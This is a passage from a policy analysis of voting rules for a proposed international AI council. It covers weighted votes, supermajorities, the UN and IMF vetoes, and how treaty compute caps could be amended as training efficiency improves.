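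The critics also fear that a simple majority could avoid the two-thirds rule by labeling an important question "procedural". This objection is less convincing because, under the Convention, the stricter rule applies when members disagree about which rule to use, and the 1994 Agreement left that provision in place.

Although the United States remains outside the Authority, companies are seeking to mine the seabed with American backing. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under American law to mine in international waters. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects the US government to decide by mid-December 2026. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that the areas claimed under the American system now rival the Authority's own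 licences in size. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* (2026) describes how the Authority's members unanimously defended its exclusive right to regulate such mining in July, but they cannot outvote a non-member. An AI council without the United States or China would likewise be unable to outvote the absent country on limits to training runs.

### Choosing between weights and chambers

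The United States has joined international bodies both with and without weighted votes, so its record does not show that powerful states insist on them. Votes are weighted at the World Bank and at the IMF, where an 85% majority requirement gives the United States a veto. At the IAEA and the WTO, it has one vote like every other member. At ITER, an international fusion project, it has about 9% of the votes and the EU about 45%, but the budget, new members and many other questions require unanimity. The United States accepted this small share, presumably in part because nobody could overrule it on those questions. A powerful state may care more about having a reliable way to block decisions than about how many votes it has.

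Chambers can offer this, depending on the voting rule. Suppose MIRI's 15-member council added a chamber of the United States and China. If a motion failed only when a majority of the chamber opposed it, both countries would have to vote against it to block it, because a majority of two is two. If a majority had to approve it, either country could block it by withholding support. The Seabed Authority uses the first, weaker rule, which would not reassure either country about being outvoted.

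If each country had a veto, the council could never lower a training cap or stop a system over the objection of the country most affected. It would still have one advantage over MIRI's two-member council, because the United States and China would need the votes of at least six other members to pass anything, even under a simple majority.

Weighted votes work less well when two rivals both have to join. Under any plan that gives the United States 52%, China would have to accept decisions that Washington can make alone. If the two countries instead had equal weights of, say, 40% each, they could pass any decision together and either could block a two-thirds vote, while all the other countries combined could do neither.

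Drafters must also choose what to base the weights on. Forethought's review notes that weighted votes spread among organisations for trading commodities, which could base them on exports and imports. Equity is an equally clear measure for a joint project that members pay for. A council that regulates everyone's AI has no such obvious measure. Weighting votes by computing power would reward countries for building more of it, and weighting them by population would give the United States far fewer votes than China or India. Separate chambers avoid the need for exact weights, but drafters must still decide who belongs in each one, and they would have to revise the list as the industry changed.

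Less powerful states have reason to be wary of both methods. According to Forethought's review, weighted voting makes it easier to attract powerful countries but is associated with lower compliance and a greater risk that those countries will exploit the others. Developing countries campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s, although some supported it in development banks and commodity agreements. Wealthier countries have been less concerned. The United Kingdom joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% of the votes, and the Netherlands with about 1%.

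Some organisations combine the two methods. At the International Coffee Organization, if consensus fails, appointing an executive director requires 70% of the exporting members' votes and 70% of the importing members' votes. Big exporters can outvote small ones, but they cannot overrule the countries that buy their coffee. The Council of the EU normally requires the support of 55% of its members, representing 65% of the population. At least four countries must oppose a proposal to block it on population grounds, so the three largest cannot do this on their own.

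An AI council could use a similar double test. One chamber might contain the countries with leading developers or essential chip factories, with votes weighted by their role in the industry. The other might contain all other countries, with one vote each. A new limit would need a majority in both. Countries that mainly use AI could then block a rule written to benefit those that make it, which they could not do under Forethought's plan. But a country with most of the votes in the first chamber could still block any new limit alone, so the drafters would have to cap its share below half, as Intelsat's members eventually did.

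## Supermajority rules and deadlock

Both MIRI drafts, Forethought's plan and the Seabed Authority's Council require more than a simple majority for at least some decisions. A higher threshold protects members from decisions they oppose but makes deadlock more likely. The size of that increase depends on the number of votes required and on how the members are divided.

### How many members can block a motion

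If a motion needs k of a council's n votes, any n − k + 1 members can block it, because they leave only k − 1 others to vote for it. On a council of 15 with a two-thirds rule, a motion needs 10 votes, so any 6 members can block it. If the rule counts only votes cast, abstentions and absences lower both the number of votes needed to pass a motion and the number needed to block it.

Suppose each of the 15 members has a 60% chance of supporting a motion, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly j members support it is the number of ways to choose j members from 15, multiplied by 0.6^j × 0.4^(15−j). If the motion needs k votes, its chance of passing is the sum of these chances for every j from k to 15. The table shows the results for four rules, then for two cases in which members vote in blocs.

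| Rule | Votes needed | Votes that block | Passes if members are independent | Passes with three blocs of five | Passes with two rival blocs of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 | 79% | 65% | 65% |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 | 40% | 65% | 0% |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 4 | 9% | 22% | 0% |
| Unanimity | 15 | 1 | 0.05% | 22% | 0% |

If members vote independently, raising the threshold from eight votes to ten roughly halves the chance that a motion passes. The effect is smaller when support is broader. If each member has an 80% chance of voting yes, 65% of motions still pass under a three-quarters rule, but only 3.5% pass if the vote must be unanimous.

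But allies often vote together. In the three-bloc column, each group of five votes as one and has a 60% chance of supporting the motion. Any two blocs supply ten votes, so a two-thirds rule is no harder to satisfy than a simple majority. The last column shows what a council split between American and Chinese partners might look like. One bloc of six always supports the motion, a rival bloc of six always opposes it, and each of the three remaining members has a 60% chance of voting yes. The motion can get nine votes at most, so it sometimes passes under a simple majority but never under a two-thirds rule.

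The figures are also based on a motion that doesn't change. Sponsors who expect too few votes will usually weaken a motion until enough members accept it, so a high threshold may lead to a weak decision where the table shows no decision.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The best-known theory of how to choose a threshold comes from the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962). In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. That person expects some harm from decisions that others make against their wishes. The expected harm is greatest if any one member can act for the whole group, and it falls to zero under unanimity. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort as more members have to agree. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the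 effort of reaching agreement.

Reaching a decision gets much harder as the required majority approaches unanimity, because members can hold out for concessions. If a motion needs 10 of 15 votes and one member demands too much for its support, the sponsors can seek another member's vote instead. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each member has a reason to hold out.

The table applies the theory to a 15-member council with invented costs.

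| Votes needed | Harm from being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if the harm doubles | Total if the cost of deciding doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 6 | 34 | 62 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 31 | 51 | 42 |
| 12 | 12 | 20 | 32 | 44 | 52 |
| 15 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 140 |

Under the starting assumptions, a two-thirds rule is best. A three-quarters rule is better if members have twice as much to lose from a bad decision, and a simple majority is better if they have twice as much to lose from delay. Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommend different rules for different decisions, with the strictest for those that could take away people's property or rights. International organisations seem to follow a similar pattern. Forethought finds that their strictest rules usually cover money, security and amendments. The theory is hard to apply to an order to stop a profitable AI system,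 because both a mistaken order and a slow one could do great harm.

Members must also compare each rule with having no council. If they expected a loss of 50 from unregulated AI, measured on the same scale, a council that needed unanimity would be worse than none, because its total is 70.

Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, and would expect a group to choose it only if it happened to minimize the group's costs. If only the cost of reaching a decision mattered, they write in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the most efficient rule would be dictatorship. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, shows that differently shaped cost curves can make several thresholds equally good.

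A larger problem for AI is that the theory assumes members can't predict which side of a vote they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance to a group with lasting coalitions when one starts with a clear advantage. The United States and China already know that most limits on advanced AI would fall on their own companies. Their negotiators would look for a rule that let them block such limits, even if another rule would be better for members on average.

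### Whether a simple majority is special

A mathematical result from ten years earlier gives simple majority rule a much stronger position. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them as follows:

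- Universal domain: the rule produces a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap votes with each other.
- Neutrality: if every member reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some members switch to an option, the result never moves away from it, and a tie breaks in its favour.

Supermajority rules with a default outcome are not neutral, because they favor that outcome. Suppose lowering a training cap takes ten of 15 votes. Supporters need ten votes and opponents need six, whereas under a simple majority each side needs eight. If nine members vote to lower the cap, it stays where it is. It would also stay if all 15 reversed their votes, leaving six in favor. These rules still treat members equally, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* notes, because a vote counts the same whoever casts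 it.

May's theorem is therefore an argument against supermajorities only if the two options deserve equal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as a case where they may not. An AI council could similarly presume against a training run that could cause irreversible harm. That would justify requiring a supermajority to allow the run, but would be a reason against requiring one to forbid it.

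The theorem also applies only to choices between two options. With three or more, majority voting can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose a council of 15 is choosing among a lower cap, a licensing system and the current rules, and its members form three groups of five.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower cap | Licensing | Current rules |
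| B | Licensing | Current rules | Lower cap |
| C | Current rules | Lower cap | Licensing |

The lower cap beats licensing by ten votes to five, licensing beats the current rules by ten to five, and the current rules beat the lower cap by ten to five. Whichever option the council adopts, ten members prefer the same alternative. A two-thirds rule doesn't prevent this cycle, because ten of the 15 votes satisfy it. A threshold of 11 would prevent a cycle among three options, but four options would require 12. In general, the threshold must exceed (m − 1)/m of the votes to rule out every cycle among m options.

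Only unanimity prevents cycles for any number of options and any set of views. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) showed that a much lower threshold is enough if members' views are sufficiently alike. Caplin and Nalebuff treat each proposal as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, such as the level of the cap and the strictness of inspections, and assume that each member prefers proposals closer to its own ideal. If the ideals form a single cluster that thins out from the centre, no alternative can get 64% of the votes against the average ideal.

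For d issues, the threshold is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. This gives 50% for one issue, 56% for two and 58% for three, and it never rises above about 63.2%. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later extended the result to a wider range of views.

On a council of 15, 64% means ten votes, the same number that allowed a cycle in the example. The two results are consistent because Caplin and Nalebuff assume there are no divisions like the example's three separate camps. Their result also describes a large population of voters, so it is only a rough guide to 15 governments. A simple majority would be enough to avoid cycles if the council disagreed only about the level of a cap, but 64% might not be enough if it were split into American and Chinese camps over several issues.

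### Who gains from a high threshold

Supporters of supermajority rules often say that these rules protect minorities. But McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it makes bad decisions easier to overturn.

In one of McGann's examples, eight voters belong to three camps of three, three and two. A simple majority is five votes, so any two camps can win together, and the smallest is as useful a partner as the others. If the threshold rises to six, the only pair that can win is the two larger camps, and the smallest loses all its bargaining power. At seven, no two camps can win, and the existing arrangement may stay in place.

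A blocking minority may defend an arrangement that it would like to change. For example, states that wanted a slightly higher training cap might refuse to reopen the question for fear of getting a much higher one. McGann cites a 1987 experiment in which voters behaved this way. He also points out that technology can change what a law does while its wording stays the same. A supermajority rule that keeps a cap on computation fixed would therefore not preserve the level of safety members intended when they agreed to it.

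This argument holds only if coalitions shift. A minority that never finds partners can't overturn anything, however low the threshold. The Soviet Union described being in that position when it complained of an automatic Western majority at the IAEA, and majority rule did not reassure it. McGann also assumes that members choose the rule without knowing their interests or what the existing arrangement will be. A country that knows it will like the existing arrangement has good reason to want a high threshold.

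Repeated votes can also give the least flexible members an advantage. In *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, Kwiek (2012) models a committee that keeps voting until one of two options gets the required majority, while delay harms every member. The member in the middle effectively decides under a simple majority, but a supermajority rule shifts power to members with more extreme views.

In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg traces supermajorities back to the election of popes. Cardinals once had to agree unanimously, and a two-thirds rule let them decide despite persistent disagreement. Supermajorities became mainly a restraint on majorities only in the past two centuries. A two-thirds rule can therefore cause deadlock or relieve it, depending on the alternative. An AI council would decide more slowly under a two-thirds rule than under a simple majority, but much faster than under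 the consensus that MIRI's November draft requires.

Schwartzberg objects that supermajorities give extra weight to people who prefer the status quo. In 2005, a proposed electoral system in British Columbia won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but the province kept the old system because the change needed 60%. Schwartzberg also argues that a supermajority threshold can't ensure that only vulnerable minorities benefit from it. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest that supermajority rules in the US Senate protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights.

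This objection applies well to an AI council. The six votes that block a two-thirds decision could come from small states afraid of losing access to the technology, or from rich states protecting their developers. The rest of Schwartzberg's case applies less easily because it rests on equal respect for citizens' judgement. One vote per state doesn't provide that when India has more than a billion people and some members have fewer than a million.

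### The rules that states have chosen

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) provides the widest evidence on actual voting rules. It identifies 334 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, with clear information about voting for 266 of them. It sorts the organisations into three main types, which are unanimity, weighted votes, and majority rules that give each member an equal vote. By Forethought's rough summary, about 45% use majority rules, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes.

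Blake and Payton then tested which features of an organisation went with which voting rule. For an organisation without special features, such as a major power among its founders, their model gives about a 50% chance of unanimity with five founding members, 25% with 15, and almost none with more than 40. A focus on security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Being a bank or fund raises the chance of weighted votes by 76 points, while having a major power among the founders raises it by only eight.

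Broad membership would favour majority voting in an AI council, while the council's bearing on national security would favour unanimity. Founders sometimes give way on voting rules to a state they particularly need. When bauxite-producing countries set up an association, Australia, the only developed country among the founders, wanted unanimity, and the others agreed in order to secure its membership.

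The data have important limits for this purpose. For each organisation, Blake and Payton coded only the voting rule that its highest body used for ordinary decisions when the organisation was founded. That body almost always includes every member, so the data are of little use for studying small executive councils. Blake and Payton also put simple majorities and supermajorities in the same category. Information was easier to find on organisations with a major power or an economic purpose, so the sample probably contains too many of them.

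Blake and Payton recorded which voting rules states chose, but did not measure how often organisations failed to act. Comparing failures by voting rule would be difficult anyway, because states tend to choose unanimity for the subjects on which they least trust each other, so a security organisation might deadlock often under any rule. Organisations that require unanimity can sometimes act quickly. In March 2011, Turkey used NATO's consensus rule to delay planning for the Libya campaign, but NATO had taken command of the whole operation by the end of the month.

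In a survey that Forethought summarises, people who worked at international organisations thought that consensus rules made the organisations worse at solving problems. Their views are indirect evidence of how the rules affect results. Many organisations nevertheless use consensus. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) examined 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making, which she interprets as a move towards greater opacity.

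The formal threshold still matters when nobody calls a vote. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Payton, 2010) reports that the UN General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, and that the WTO hardly ever votes. Payton argues that governments bargain "in the shadow of the vote". A member that knows it would lose a vote has little reason to hold out, while one that could block the motion can demand changes first. Members may also disagree about when consensus has failed. Law of the Sea negotiators could vote on the text only after a two-thirds majority agreed that they had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

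### The Security Council veto

A Security Council resolution passes only if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against it. Any seven members can therefore block a resolution, and any permanent member can block one alone. An abstention by a permanent member doesn't count as a veto, and the veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions.

The Soviet Union cast the first veto in the UN Security Council in February 1946. By the end of 2024, the permanent members had cast roughly 300, including about 120 by the Soviet Union and then Russia and more than 80 by the United States. France and the United Kingdom have not cast one since 1989. These totals are a poor measure of deadlock. They leave out proposals that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain, and they include some that sponsors put forward mainly to embarrass the country that would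 block them.

The UN Security Council adopted 646 resolutions in its first 44 years, from 1946 to 1989, and 638 in the next ten. The veto rule had not changed, but the Cold War had ended. The permanent members cast no vetoes between June 1990 and early May 1993. Most of the earlier paralysis must therefore have come from rivalry between the powers, although the veto allowed them to act on that rivalry by blocking resolutions.

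Cold War rivalry was intense in 1950, but the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded the South. On 27 June, the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea. The resolution got seven votes, the minimum it needed on the Council, which then had 11 members. A Soviet delegate would certainly have vetoed it. The vote is the closest evidence we have of what the Council would do without a veto. But President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces to help South Korea before the vote, so the United States would have fought in any case. The resolution mainly helped it recruit allies.

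Several recent drafts would have passed easily without the veto.

| Date | What the draft would have done | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2014 | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13 | 2 (Russia, China) | 0 |
| 25 February 2022 | Demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine | 11 | 1 (Russia) | 3 |
| 8 December 2023 | Demand a ceasefire in Gaza | 13 | 1 (United States) | 1 |
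| 20 November 2024 | Demand a ceasefire in Gaza | 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 |

The veto stopped all four texts, but adopting them would not necessarily have changed events. Five days after the Ukraine vote, the General Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to five, and Russia did not withdraw. This is an imperfect test because the Assembly can't bind states, but it is hard to believe that Russia would have obeyed a binding demand. In March 2024, the United States abstained, allowing the Security Council to demand a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan, but the fighting continued.

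The veto of the Syrian referral, by contrast, probably prevented a real investigation by the International Criminal Court, though the court might have struggled to arrest anyone. Syria was not a party to the court, so a referral was the practical way to give it jurisdiction over crimes there, and prosecutors could have started work without Russia's help. The Council had already referred Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011.

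The veto also limited the routes for UN aid to Syria. The Council had authorised the UN to deliver supplies across the border without the Syrian government's consent, but it had to keep renewing that authorisation. In December 2019, Russia and China vetoed a renewal that 13 members supported. Three weeks later, with the authorisation about to end, the Council accepted two border crossings, down from four. Nearly every member had wanted to keep more than two open, and without the veto they could have done so.

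The great powers insisted on the veto in 1945, and without it some of them might have stayed out of the UN or left after losing an important vote. The smaller states wanted a threshold high enough that the permanent members would need votes from elected ones. The resulting rule makes it hard for anyone to act, but it has kept all five powers in the same organisation for eight decades.

### The IMF's 85% rule

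At the IMF, most decisions need only a majority of the weighted votes. Changes to members' quotas, which determine how much they pay in and most of their voting power, need 85%, as do amendments to the IMF's founding agreement. Members who together hold more than 15% of the votes can therefore block these changes. The United States has between 16% and 17% and is the only country that can do so alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14%, slightly too little to block a change. When the American share was about to fall below 20% in the 1970s, members raised the majority needed for amendments from 80% to 85%, so the United States kept its veto.

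In December 2010, the IMF's governors agreed to double the quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies such as China. They hoped to complete the reform by October 2012. The American government had helped to negotiate it, but Congress didn't approve it until December 2015. By then, members with more than three-quarters of the votes had accepted the central amendment. It took effect in January 2016, more than three years late.

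The 85% rule caused much of this delay. A 75% threshold would have let the reform take effect earlier, and the other members did not need American soldiers or courts to carry it out. The American president supported the change, so governments were not deadlocked in the usual sense. The dispute was within the American legislature, and the 85% rule allowed it to hold up the reform for the whole organisation.

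The IMF kept lending throughout. In 2012, countries promised it more than $450 billion in additional loans, which reduced the need for larger quotas. The dispute over voting power was harder to resolve. Many observers thought the delay strengthened China's interest in building its own institutions, including the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened the same month the reform took effect.

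The IMF also needs 85% of the votes to create new reserve assets, which it distributes to all its members, so the United States can block a distribution alone. During the first months of the pandemic in 2020, many governments wanted a large distribution, but the United States and India opposed it. India, with less than 3% of the votes, could not have blocked it alone. After a change of president, the United States supported the idea, and in August 2021 the IMF distributed assets worth $650 billion.

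Disagreement among members was a more important obstacle to further changes in voting shares than the American veto. The United States did not want an increase in IMF quotas, and the review that finished in February 2020 ended without one. In December 2023, the governors agreed to raise every quota by half and leave the shares unchanged. European countries stood to lose from a new division and together have enough votes to block one. Even without an American veto, China and the other countries that wanted larger shares would have faced a difficult negotiation.

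Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, think the main problem with such rules is the intellectual difficulty of designing a system that allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests, rather than politics. The IMF's quota reform fits this explanation well, because a slightly lower threshold would have solved most of the problem. The Security Council's failures fit it less well, because no voting rule would have made Russia willing to leave Ukraine.

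A high threshold does the most damage when the supporters of a decision could carry it out without the objector's help, as with the IMF reform or aid to Syria. An AI council would make some such decisions, such as hiring more inspectors or restricting chip exports to a country outside the agreement. Its members could lower the threshold for these without asking the United States or China to give up control over their own companies. A lower threshold would help less with an order to stop an American developer, because the American government would have to enforce it.

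## Changing the operating limits

Drafters usually make an agreement's numerical limits easy to change and the rest of it difficult. Lowering the training cap from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 changes only a number. Extending the agreement from training models to running them gives members a new obligation, and letting ten of a council's 15 members decide what used to require all of them affects every later decision.

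### Numbers, treaty text and voting rules

Environmental treaties also have to keep up with changing science. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 691 of them and found amendment rules in 335. Those 335 treaties contain 491 procedures. Of these, 163 apply only to annexes, which typically list things like banned substances or protected species. Most procedures still give every party a veto. The others often let outvoted states opt out.

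States had amended treaties with a written amendment procedure 1.42 times on average, and those without one 0.10 times. This doesn't prove that a procedure makes change easier, because states may write one mainly when they expect to need it. Bélanger and Morin also found that treaties between very unequal economies were less likely to include a procedure, and that the procedures they did include gave each state more control. Dominant states seem reluctant to sign agreements that others can amend without their consent, which could be a problem for any AI agreement that needs the United States and China.

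MIRI's two drafts differ sharply in how they treat the three kinds of change.

| What changes | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| The training cap | The secretariat proposes, and a majority of the Executive Council approves | The technical body decides, but the United States or China can veto |
| The treaty's articles | Every party accepts, or the council recommends the change and no party rejects it within 90 days | The United States and China agree |
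| The voting rules | The same as for the articles | The United States and China agree |

In the September draft, changing the cap takes fewer steps than changing the annexes, because the Conference of all parties doesn't vote on it. Amendments are much harder to pass. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, a third of the parties must support an amendment before anyone formally considers it, and then every party must accept it. Under the 90-day route, a silent party counts as agreeing, so the amendment doesn't have to wait for every government to act, but a single objection still stops it. If 190 parties each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, only about 15% of amendments would pass.

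The November draft has the opposite problem, and few parliaments would agree to join on its terms. The two governments on the council can rewrite the whole agreement, and the other parties can only send them recommendations. An amendment takes effect as soon as both agree, so no other parliament would get to ratify it. A country that objected could withdraw with a year's notice, but Scher and colleagues would require it to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before leaving.

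A compromise already exists in nuclear arms control. Under the 1963 test-ban treaty, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, the three original parties (Hansard, 1963). Once a majority that includes those three has ratified the amendment, it binds every party. An AI agreement could similarly require the consent of the United States, China and a majority of all parties. Other countries would then have a real say, but none of them could block an amendment alone.

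### How quickly a fixed cap goes out of date

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it. They use computation as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The proxy becomes less accurate as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, in t years a training run of fixed size will achieve what would take g^t times as much computation today.

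| | Threefold gains a year | Sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a fixed cap after one year | 3 times as much computation | 6 times |
| After two years | 9 times | 36 times |
| After three years | 27 times | 216 times |
| Time until the effect is 100 times as great | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

If training became six times more efficient each year, a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after two years, achieve as much as a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP does today. To keep the cap's effect constant, the council would have to lower it to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

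The November draft requires no approval for training runs below a hundredth of its cap. If gains continued at sixfold a year, a developer could in about two and a half years achieve without approval what the drafters now want to forbid. The draft could therefore go about that long without revision (last row of the table).

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which would slow these gains if governments could enforce it. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size could make a cap obsolete before the council next meets.

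A limit can also be too high from the start. In January 2026, Forethought proposed that members of its joint project need approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Two models near the frontier in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. Forethought's limit is at least 200 times higher, so neither training run would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues also found too little public data to estimate the training compute of many other models confidently, so the council would need access to developers' own records to set a sensible limit.

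The council could avoid some of this work by agreeing on a schedule in advance. For example, the cap might fall to a third of its previous level each year. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers could still do twice as much under the cap each year, but after two years they could do four times as much, compared with 36 times under a fixed cap. Members would also have to vote to stop or change the scheduled cuts, whereas a fixed cap stays in place until they vote to lower it.

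The technical body would need evidence to correct the schedule. Under the November draft, it can test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need revising. These tests would show what developers can achieve with a given amount of computation, but they would not cover models trained in secret.

### Whether raising a limit should take more votes

The usual argument for making a limit harder to loosen than to tighten is that setting it too high is the more serious mistake. A cap that is too low delays useful products, but the council can raise it later. If the cap is too high, a developer may train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap afterwards would not recover any copies of it.

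If wrongly raising a cap would do nine times as much harm as wrongly leaving it in place, members should vote to raise it only if they are at least 90% sure that the higher cap is safe. In general, if wrongly raising the cap does harm L and wrongly leaving it in place does harm K, the minimum probability of safety they should require is L/(L + K).

This is a good reason for each member to be cautious, but it doesn't show that raising a cap should take more votes. If every member already demands 90% certainty, a two-thirds rule adds a second layer of caution. The higher threshold makes more sense if some governments would vote to help their own companies whatever the evidence showed.

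Suppose a council of 15 could lower its cap with eight votes but needed ten to raise it. If each member independently had a 60% chance of supporting a motion, as in the earlier example, a proposal to lower the cap would pass 79% of the time and a proposal to raise it 40% of the time.

This could leave the council stuck with a mistake. Eight members might lower the cap after an alarming report that later proved wrong. Even if nine members then wanted to restore the old level, they would be one vote short. Members who foresaw this might refuse to support a cut that they would have accepted if it expired after a few months. Countries that could not get a limit raised might also leave. *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It's September draft allows a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

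Efficiency gains provide a stronger argument for treating cuts and increases differently. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, even a council that halved its cap every year would allow the equivalent of three times as much computation as the year before. A rule that made every change equally hard would therefore favour looser limits over time. This supports making cuts easy, but it doesn't show that increases must be very hard.

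The council could set a schedule for lowering the cap and require different majorities to depart from it. A simple majority could lower the cap faster than scheduled, but slowing or reversing the decline would take two-thirds. Emergency cuts would expire after a fixed period, so members could support them without committing to them permanently.

### The thirty-day power in MIRI's drafts

Both MIRI drafts let the director-general immediately change the training cap, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". A change needs the Executive Council's approval to last longer than 30 days.

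The September draft makes approval fairly easy. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the director-general should first seek consensus. If there is none within 24 hours, a majority of the council members present and voting can keep the change. This takes eight votes if all 15 members vote, but only six if a quorum of ten attends, and fewer if any of them abstain.

Six members out of 15 could therefore keep an emergency cut in place, which would be useful in a crisis. But the draft also allows emergency increases on the same terms. A director-general who thought developers urgently needed a more powerful model to defend against cyberattacks could raise the cap, and six members could keep the increase in place. The ordinary procedure for changing the cap also treats increases and cuts alike.

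This fits oddly with the two-thirds rule for exemptions. With all 15 members voting, the council would need ten votes to let one medical project exceed the cap, but only eight to raise the cap for everyone.

The director-general provides some protection, because the council can approve only changes that the secretariat proposes. If eight members wanted a higher cap and the director-general refused to propose one, they would need ten votes to remove the director-general. The director-general could also delay a cut that most members wanted by refusing to propose it.

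Under the November draft, an emergency change lasts beyond 30 days only if both the United States and China approve it. For example, the director-general might lower the cap after researchers discover a much more efficient way to train models. If the American government objected because its companies would lose the most, the cut would lapse after 30 days, so developers could wait until it expired.

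Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule for amendments makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". They also worry that overzealous officials could impose pointless restrictions. Consensus does prevent either country from loosening the agreement alone, but it also lets either country veto tighter limits, and the cap becomes less effective every year that they cannot agree to lower it.

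The wording also seems to make an emergency change harder to keep in force than a routine one. The technical body's routine changes to the thresholds are subject to a veto, so they presumably stand if neither country objects. An emergency change needs approval, so it would lapse if one country failed to answer.

A better default would be for an emergency cut to last for a fixed period, perhaps up to six months, unless both countries voted to end it sooner. The two governments appoint the director-general jointly, so neither would be giving this power to someone it had not accepted. Drafters should also bar the director-general from reissuing the same change every 30 days, which neither draft does.

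### Lifting a moratorium on "compelling evidence"

An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The parties would review the ban's threshold at least once a year and negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it was possible to build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

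This puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift the ban. Wanting the economic benefits would not be enough. But someone has to decide whether the evidence is compelling, and the articles on thresholds and the agency include no voting rule for that decision. A director, a panel of scientists or a board of governments might each reach a different conclusion from the same test results.

The agency would also do its own research into controlling powerful AI. Its staff might therefore have to judge whether their own work had succeeded, and they could reasonably want to see it used. A separate body would be better placed to assess the evidence, and the treaty could list what that body must find before a vote.

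Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including a several-year record of solving problems in making AI systems follow human intentions, and strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open, and the articles on training limits and revisions don't require the council to check that any such conditions are met before raising the cap.

Miotti's clause has another gap. Lifting the computation threshold would leave in force a separate paragraph that bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much computation they require. Developers still could not build the systems whose safety the agency had just confirmed. The parties would presumably have to amend the treaty as well.

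Forethought's proposed organisation could adjust the 10^27 limit as AI capabilities and efficiency change. The proposal's list of major decisions includes treaty amendments but not changes to this limit, so a simple majority would be enough. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide alone when other members' AI projects needed approval. The limit also helps determine which non-members are in good standing, so lowering it would restrict them too.

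### The Montreal Protocol's fast and slow routes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for adjusting limits on chemicals it already covers than for adding new obligations. Under the original text, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes, the parties must try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can decide, provided they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals.

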